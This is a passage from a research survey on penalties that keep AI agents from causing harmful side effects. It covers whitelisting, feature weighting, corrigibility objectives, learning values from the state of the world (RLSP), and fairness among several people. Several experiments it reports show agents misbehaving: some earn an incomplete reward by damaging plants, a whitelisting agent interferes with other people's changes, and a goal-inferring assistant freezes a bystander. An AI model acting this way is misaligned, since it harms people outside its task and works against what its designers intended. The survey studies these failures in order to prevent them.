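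Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), consider an agent that starts without a safe plan. They want it to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

### Listing permitted changes

*Worrying about the Vase* (2018), which Turner wrote as TurnTrout, proposes a list of changes instead of features. The method, which he called whitelisting, allows a few kinds of change and penalizes all others.

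The agent divides what it observes into objects and estimates the probability that each object belongs to each class, such as "vase" or "broken glass". When it acts, some of these probabilities change. The penalty is proportional to the probability that moves between classes in ways the list doesn't permit. For example, if the agent was 95% sure an object was a vase, but is only 5% sure after seeing the pieces, 0.9 of the probability has moved. People can extend the list by showing the agent examples of acceptable changes.

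The list treats a change and its reverse separately, so it can allow a vase to be repaired without allowing one to be broken. It can also allow a sealed canister to be destroyed without allowing the gas to escape, so a designer can treat those two outcomes differently without weighting the canister's values. In a comment on the post, Krakovna called this directionality a very important property because it distinguishes causing an irreversible event from preventing one.

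Turner tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated gridworlds with noise in the agent's object recognition. At reasonable noise levels, the whitelisting agent caused no side effects, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. This was an easy test of whether a list can cover what matters, because vases were the obvious danger in these worlds and the agent already had a class for them.

Turner described several weaknesses himself:

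- The agent may also try to stop other people from making changes that are not on the list. He called this clinginess, and it is a form of interference. Krakovna suggested an inaction baseline as a partial remedy.
- Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data but leaves the object a hard drive, so it produces no penalty.
- An agent that comes to see a floor as many separate tiles may no longer treat removing a tile as breaking the floor.

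Forgetting to list a harmless change only makes the agent less useful, which is safer than forgetting to forbid a harmful one. But the hard drive example shows that this protection covers only changes the agent's classes can express.

Krakovna asked Turner how his method, whitelisting, compared with that of Zhang and colleagues. Turner replied that the Zhang method required a complete list of possible side effects, and that it was unclear how to define features outside a toy world. For example, a door might be closed but unlocked, or slightly ajar, and someone would have to decide when it counts as open. He also preferred a penalty to a constraint because an important task could outweigh a penalty. He acknowledged that whitelisting assumes a reliable way to divide the world into objects and recognize their classes.

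### Equal weights on variables

*Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) uses feature weights while an agent learns skills, before it has a task. A skill is a reusable way of behaving, such as picking up a hammer. In the paper's experiments, the agent learns to control one target variable with each skill, and it incurs a penalty for any difference between the starting and final values of the other variables.

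The weight on each variable is λ divided by the largest possible change in it, so a variable that runs from 0 to k has weight λ/k. The penalty for changing one variable therefore lies between 0 and λ, whatever its units. This is equivalent to putting all features on the same scale and weighting them equally.

They tested the skills in two gridworlds with possible side effects. In ForageWorld, the agent collects resources and can trample three plants, which never grow back. In MudWorld, it has to walk through mud to reach a treasure and then leaves a muddy trail. They trained agents to use the skills with a reward that ignored the plants and the number of muddy squares, but also measured performance on the full task, which counted both. Agents with focused skills did well on the full task in both worlds, while agents with ordinary skills earned the incomplete reward by causing damage.

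Without the penalty (λ = 0), agents with focused skills could not complete the full task in MudWorld. Performance generally improved as λ rose but fell slightly when λ was too high. In a third world, where the agent could collect four tools, focused skills reached 2.7 to 5.3 times as many states as ordinary skills, by a combined coverage measure. The side-effect penalty therefore did not prevent the agent from exploring.

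An earlier method, DUSDi, shows why the penalty has to measure change directly. DUSDi tries to keep the choice of skill from affecting variables other than that skill's target. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that a robot arm could meet this goal by knocking over a cup of coffee with every skill, because the cup would then end up the same way whichever skill the arm used. Skills learned with DUSDi damaged plants in ForageWorld, and agents that used them failed the full task in MudWorld.

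Weighting every variable equally still counts some that nobody cares about. The agent's own position was one of the variables, so the learned skills for collecting an object included returning to the starting square afterwards. Three of the six variables in ForageWorld recorded whether a particular plant had been destroyed. The results are good evidence that a penalty on listed features can make up for an incomplete reward, but the experimenters had already listed the features that mattered. They hope to extend the method beyond variables defined in advance.

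### A few chosen functions

A designer can also restrict the count to a few functions that describe important abilities. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this for a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction and lets people shut it down. The agent's objective has five parts, which reward, in order of priority, deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task.

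The part for low impact adapts AUP to an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world. The designer chooses k auxiliary functions u_1 to u_k, each with values between 0 and 1. The penalty is

(1/k) · Σ_i |E_b[u_i] − E_b′[u_i]|

In this formula, b is the agent's belief about the state before it acts, b′ is its belief about what will follow, and E is the expected value under each belief. One possible function is 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. Another could indicate whether the power supply is preserved.

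Because the penalty is an average, each function counts for less as the list grows. An action that lowers the switch's probability of working from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty when there are two functions but only 0.01 when there are 50. Nayebi's design avoids this for the switch by also giving it a separate part of the objective, with a higher weight than the whole impact penalty.

He proves that, if the gaps between the weights are large enough, an agent following the best policy in a one-step model waits for human approval, tells the truth and leaves the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. If the agent has learned only approximations of the five parts, the bound on its chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors.

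The proofs do not depend on which auxiliary functions the designer chooses, so they cannot show that the choice is right. If the functions covered only the off switch and the power supply, releasing poisonous gas would add nothing to the impact penalty. The person whose approval the agent has to wait for would then have to prevent it. Penalizing changes to a few chosen features and leaving the rest to human approval suits corrigibility better than side effects in general, because a designer can list the off switch in advance but not everything in a house that the agent might damage.

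### The burden on the designer

Krakovna and colleagues considered feature-based methods promising but objected that needing a set of features "increases the burden on the reward designer". In their earlier paper, they had discussed the queries of Zhang and colleagues and a method that infers which features matter from the state in which people have left the world. They wrote that such methods "are not general in their present form".

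One reply is that counting states already depends on a choice of features, since a designer who leaves dust out of the description in effect gives it a weight of zero. Turner made a similar point in his post on whitelisting when he asked which level of detail a reachability penalty should use.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) adds that an agent's description of the world often includes only the features relevant to its task. If that description omits the vase, neither counting states nor counting features can protect it. Klassen and colleagues list the same limitation for their planner, which needs a description detailed enough to show whether a vase is broken.

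This reply shows that designers have to choose, but not that the two choices take equal work. To count states, an agent only has to tell them apart, perhaps by comparing images. Feature weights also require someone or something to divide those images into meaningful parts, such as vases and doors. The agents in SafeLife reduced their damage to green patterns without a list of such parts.

Reviewing features one by one also becomes impractical in a large world. Suppose a designer reviews 20 of 1,000 features and splits a total weight of 0.2 among the other 980, so that each has some protection. If one of the 980 records whether a vase is intact, breaking the vase adds only about 0.0001 to the penalty.

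Asking questions reduces this burden, because the number of questions depends on how many features a good plan might change, not on how many exist. A robot crossing one room of a large house might have to ask about only a few objects. But the method of Zhang and colleagues requires a complete model of the effects of the robot's actions to identify those objects, and the robot can ask only about features in that model.

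## Learning the weights from people

An agent can learn what it may change from questions about features, but not how bad one loss is compared with another. A designer could ask people to compare outcomes, then fit the weights to their answers. The designer could also infer the weights from how people have arranged the world, without asking them anything.

### Fitting weights to comparisons

Krakovna and colleagues proposed learning the weights from human feedback in both the relative reachability paper and the future task paper, but they didn't test the idea. In the experiments with later tasks, Krakovna and colleagues used a uniform F. A simple procedure for learning unequal weights could work like this:

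1. Show someone two possible outcomes of the agent's work, A and B, and ask which is worse.
2. Calculate the loss of reachability ℓ_s for every state s in each outcome. The penalty for A is then d_w(A) = Σ_s w_s · ℓ_s(A), and likewise for B.
3. Assume that the person calls A worse with probability 1/(1 + e^(−k·(d_w(A) − d_w(B)))), where k is higher for people who answer more consistently.
4. After many such questions, choose the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that make the recorded answers most probable.

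In the room with the vase and the canister of poisonous gas, equal weights give a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the vase and 0.67 for destroying the canister. With these penalties and k = 10, the model predicts that people will call destroying the canister worse 84% of the time. If people call it worse only 9% of the time, the weights that favour an intact vase fit their answers much better. Those weights give a penalty of 0.9 for breaking the vase and 0.67 for destroying the canister.

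Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so this procedure suits short lists of weights. A room with 11 breakable objects has 2,048 states but only 11 features, and nobody will answer enough questions to set 2,048 separate weights.

Some judgements don't fit any set of weights. Suppose people think releasing the gas is terrible, but destroying the canister or welding it shut for good is harmless. Let w_S, w_R and w_D be the total weights of the states in which the canister is sealed, released and destroyed. Destroying it has a penalty of w_S + w_R, and welding it shut has a penalty of w_R + w_D. Because the weights sum to 1, these penalties add up to 1 + w_R, so at least one of the two harmless actions has a penalty of 0.5 or more, however many comparisons people make. The problem disappears if "sealed" and "destroyed" count as a single safe condition. People's answers would therefore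 have to influence how the states are defined as well as how they are weighted.

A related approach learns the whole penalty instead of the weights inside it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) starts from the fact that autonomous systems inevitably have incomplete models of their environment. In their review of impact penalties, Lindner and colleagues describe an earlier method by the same three researchers, in which the agent learns a separate reward function that penalizes negative side effects. The agent minimizes that penalty while staying close to the best policy for its task.

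The review also suggests using an existing penalty to decide when to ask for feedback. A high penalty would prompt the agent to consult its designer instead of counting directly against the action. Equal weights might be good enough here, since a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary question.

### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

Rohin Shah, who had argued that no useful impact measure is value-agnostic, also worked on a way to learn about people's values without asking them. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observed that people have usually been living in a robot's environment before the robot arrives. If a fragile vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, the people there have probably been careful not to break it.

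An intact vase is stronger evidence that people care about it if they had more chances to break it. Suppose a resident, Alice, can cross the room by two equally long routes, one of which knocks over the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would survive one crossing with probability 1/2 and ten crossings with probability 1/1,024. If she cared a great deal, it would almost certainly survive in both cases. An intact vase therefore favours the hypothesis that she cares by about 2 to 1 after one crossing and about 1,000 to 1 after ten.

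Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) turns this reasoning into an algorithm:

1. The robot starts with a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that Alice's reward in each state is a weighted sum of them, θ·f(s), with unknown weights θ.
2. It assumes that Alice acted for T steps before it arrived. It models her as nearly always choosing the best action when the choice makes a big difference to her reward, and as choosing almost at random when it doesn't.
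3. For a given θ, it calculates the probability that Alice would have left the world in the state the robot now sees, s₀. This means adding up the probabilities of every possible past that ends in s₀: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ_τ p(τ | θ), where τ is one such past.
4. It adjusts θ little by little to make s₀ more probable. Each adjustment raises the weight of features that are more common in the plausible pasts than in the behaviour the current θ predicts, and lowers the weight of features that are less common. A prior keeps the weights close to zero unless there is evidence for larger ones.
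5. It adds the inferred reward to a multiple of the reward for its own task, and plans to maximize the total.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small gridworlds. In all but the easy version of the battery test, the robot's specified reward left out something that mattered.

- In the room with a vase, the robot has to reach a door, and a vase stands on the shortest path.
- In the toy train world, a train also runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it.
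- In the apple world, the specified reward is always zero. Two apples are already in a basket, and the robot should work out that Alice wants it to pick more.
- In the battery world, the train stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice has already used one of two batteries. The easy version rewards the robot for keeping the train running, while the hard version rewards it only for being at the door.
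- In the room with a faraway vase, the vase is on the robot's path but nowhere near the route Alice took.

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compared RLSP with a robot that followed only its specified reward, one that avoided any change to the features, and one that used relative reachability with equal weights.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
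|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Toy train | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Apples | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Batteries, easy | Pass | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Pass |
| Batteries, hard | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Faraway vase | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The robot that avoided any change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, because a preference about it would not help to explain what the robot saw. The train's position is the kind of irrelevant detail that distorts a count of states. The experimenters supplied the list of features but did not specify that this one should be ignored. Relative reachability failed the hard battery test because putting a battery in the train uses up the battery for good, which counts as a loss.

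RLSP failed with the faraway vase because Alice never had a chance to break it. The vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gave it almost no weight and walked over it. Equal weights protect this vase because they don't depend on evidence.

### How far the inference can be trusted

In these tests, the robot was given Alice's starting state. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with a uniform distribution over all states, RLSP still passed the tests it had passed before, and it also avoided breaking the faraway vase. Some of the possible starting states would have put the vase on Alice's route, so the unbroken vase became evidence about her preferences.

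The assumed length of the past, T, matters more. If T is too short, almost any aim could explain the little that Alice did. If T is too long, RLSP still learns what to avoid, because the vase seems to have stayed intact for longer, but it underestimates how much Alice wants other things done. For example, if she seems to have picked only two apples in 100 steps, RLSP infers that she doesn't care much about apples. Overestimating T is therefore safer than underestimating it when setting weights in a side-effect penalty.

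The method also confuses preferences that have the same effects on the environment. In the battery world, it inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries, because one was missing. And it assumes that people's own efforts produced anything they value. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people need but did not put in the atmosphere, so RLSP would not infer that they want it there.

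People value both oxygen and the faraway vase but have had no reason to protect them. Averaging the inferred weights with equal weights would give such things some protection.

### Larger environments

RLSP adds up every possible past, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, which samples pasts instead. One neural network predicts which action led to a given state, and another predicts the state before that action. The algorithm uses both to simulate backwards from the observed state. It then simulates forwards from the earlier state it reached, using its current estimate of the person's reward, and adjusts the estimate until the two runs have similar features. A further network learns the features from data, so nobody has to list them.

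They tested it on simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained an agent on the true reward, took one or more states from its behaviour, and used Deep RLSP to try to recover the behaviour from those states. The table gives average scores when the algorithm was given a single state. The simpler method only rewards states whose features resemble those of the observed ones.

| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Simpler method |
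|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Make a "cheetah" run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Make it run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |

Simulating the past helped with the pendulum but not with running, where a single state reveals the task because it includes the speed of each joint. Deep RLSP did better than the simpler method at copying unusual skills. From one state, it learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. The simpler method produced nothing similar.

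These results concern skills rather than side effects. Deep RLSP also reproduced the desired behaviour in the earlier gridworlds wherever the exact algorithm had, but it used the original hand-written features for those tests. The researchers found the backward-guessing networks hard to train, and the method assumes that a single person shaped the environment. They also note that a room may be messy only because its owner has been too busy to clean it.

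### Why keep the penalty?

If the weights have to come from human values, the penalty may seem redundant. Krakovna raised this objection herself on AXRP. It can be set out as follows:

1. Equal weights protect worthless and catastrophic states, so a useful penalty needs weights that reflect what people want.
2. To find those weights, someone has to learn how much people value different states.
3. An agent that knew this could pursue what people value directly, with no need to count reachable states.
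4. The penalty therefore either lacks information it needs or adds nothing to it.

There are about as many numbers to learn for the weights as for the values. In a world of 1,000 states, a set of weights contains 999 independent numbers and a value function contains 1,000. Anyone who defends the penalty therefore has to show that rough weights are good enough where rough values are not.

Krakovna and Armstrong both reply that a penalty should need less information about preferences than learning values in general. Krakovna sees work on side effects as a minimal form of value alignment, in which an agent that doesn't do exactly what people want at least avoids disasters. In an online discussion she gave RLSP as an example, since it learns what is in effect an impact measure from the starting state alone. Armstrong expects people to agree about low impact. For example, one resident might want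 the canister destroyed and another might want to keep it for fumigation, but neither wants gas in the room.

RLSP is an awkward example for Krakovna's position because it learns a reward function for the robot to maximize. The robot avoided the nearby vase and the train without calculating reachability, and RLSP outperformed relative reachability in the apple and battery worlds. But relative reachability weighted all states equally in that comparison, so the result doesn't show how a penalty with learned weights would have compared with the learned reward.

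A stronger reason to keep the penalty is that it limits the damage from mistakes. In the room with a vase, RLSP wrongly inferred that Alice slightly liked standing on carpets, because her likely routes crossed them. A robot that maximized this reward and had no other task would go and stand on a carpet. If the same mistake put extra weight on carpets in a reachability penalty, the robot would only take more care to keep them reachable. In a deterministic world with an inaction baseline, even badly chosen non-negative weights give an idle agent no reason to act, and a small error in them changes the penalty only slightly. But an agent that maximizes learned values has a reason to seek out the states those values overrate most.

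The same restraint prevents the agent from helping. Even with perfect weights, a reachability penalty would not make the robot deliver the battery, because the robot is not penalized for doing nothing. Shah and colleagues doubt that such help is always welcome, since a robot that infers tasks might do those instead of the task it was given. For a designer who only wants to prevent damage, it is an advantage that the penalty gives the robot no reason to take on other tasks.

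Krakovna also suggested that a separate penalty would be easier to interpret. This is plausible when the weights belong to named features, since anyone can read a list that gives the vase 0.4, the canister 0.6 and the dust 0. Features learned by a network, as in Deep RLSP, have no names, so the suggestion is less plausible there.

Researchers could test these replies by giving the same human feedback to an agent that learns a reward and an agent that learns only the weights of a penalty, then comparing both with an agent that uses equal weights. The test worlds would need to include trivial losses, serious losses, and losses that the feedback never mentions. If the agent with learned weights became safe after fewer answers than the agent with a learned reward, and did as much useful work, the result would support Krakovna's reply. To test Armstrong's expectation of agreement, researchers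 could check whether people who disagree about which outcomes are best still agree about which side effects are worst. To test the claim about interpretation, they could plant an error in each learned function and see which error people spot more often.

### Weights for several people

So far there has been one Alice. When several people share an environment, a designer also has to decide how much each person's options count. A penalty for several people could take the form

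Σ_i α_i · Σ_g F_i(g) · max(R_i(b; g) − R_i(c; g), 0)

where R_i is what person i can reach, F_i(g) is the chance that this person will want g, and α_i is the weight on that person. Feedback from each person could help to estimate F_i, but it can't settle α_i, which is a question of fairness.

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call the α_i "caring coefficients" and apply them to each person's expected future reward. They tested the approach in a simulated kitchen where two agents cook one after the other. The table gives the extra steps each agent needed, compared with doing its own task from the original state without considering anyone else. The middle row is based on the future task method and considers only what the first agent could do later.

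| What the first agent considers | Salad (first, next) | Peanuts (first, next) | Salt (first, next) | Cookies (first, next) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Its own later abilities | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next agent's abilities | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, the first agent only had to close the fridge to keep the food from spoiling. The other agent's abilities mattered in the next two tests. In one, it had a peanut allergy and needed a disinfected kitchen, not just a clean one. In the other, it was too short to easily reach salt on the top shelf. In the cookie test, the first agent turned on the oven in advance. These results show the benefit of considering the right person, but the first agent already knew who was coming next and what they wanted.

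Another test shows how counting everyone equally can leave someone out. The agent has to put away the only key to a mail room. Five others may need the key, each with equal probability. The nearest storage place is open to two of them, a second is open to four, and a distant one is open to all five. The agent uses the nearest place with a caring coefficient of 1, the second with 5, and the distant one only with 25. At a coefficient of 5, the fifth person's access adds just 1 point to the agent's reward, which isn't enough to make up for the longer walk.

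A very small coefficient can be enough when helping only slightly reduces the agent's own reward. In an earlier version of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had two agents share a workshop with one key. Returning the key lowered the first agent's reward by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it once the coefficient exceeded 1/90. When the coefficient exceeded 1, the first agent let the second go first, which lowered its own reward by another 8 points and raised the second's by the same amount. The combined reward was −147 when the first agent kept the key and −58 in both other cases.

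Large coefficients can also harm third parties. In one gridworld, the shortest path to an exit crosses somebody's garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces a third person to take the longer path too.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that it may be hard to choose coefficients that correct for this. Reachability avoids part of the problem because it runs from 0 to 1 for everyone, but it does not measure how strongly each person feels. They did not try to obtain a realistic distribution of other people's values, but they suggest using observation, simulation or crowdsourcing to do so. They warn that an agent with an inaccurate distribution may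 do harm while appearing considerate.

### When helping one person disempowers another

If an agent gives weight to only one person's options, it may reduce everyone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by placing a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in five-by-five gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached.

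They measured how much the bystander's next three actions influenced where things ended up, which is a version of empowerment. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this influence was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. One type of assistant learned to maximize the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Neither took the bystander into account. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered, out of 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

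| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results for the weaker assistants, but the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when planning, so it had less reason to interfere. Preserving many options for the user harmed the bystander less than serving one inferred goal, at least when the assistant was powerful.

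Some of these cases would not count as side effects under an inaction baseline. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there. The bystander was worse off than with a random assistant, which might move the box by accident, but no worse off than with an assistant that did nothing.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, with equal weights. They ran it in 110 layouts. In 106 of them, the assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward as a result. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize, and that with many bystanders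 the assistant might need to know more than is realistic about what each of them can do.
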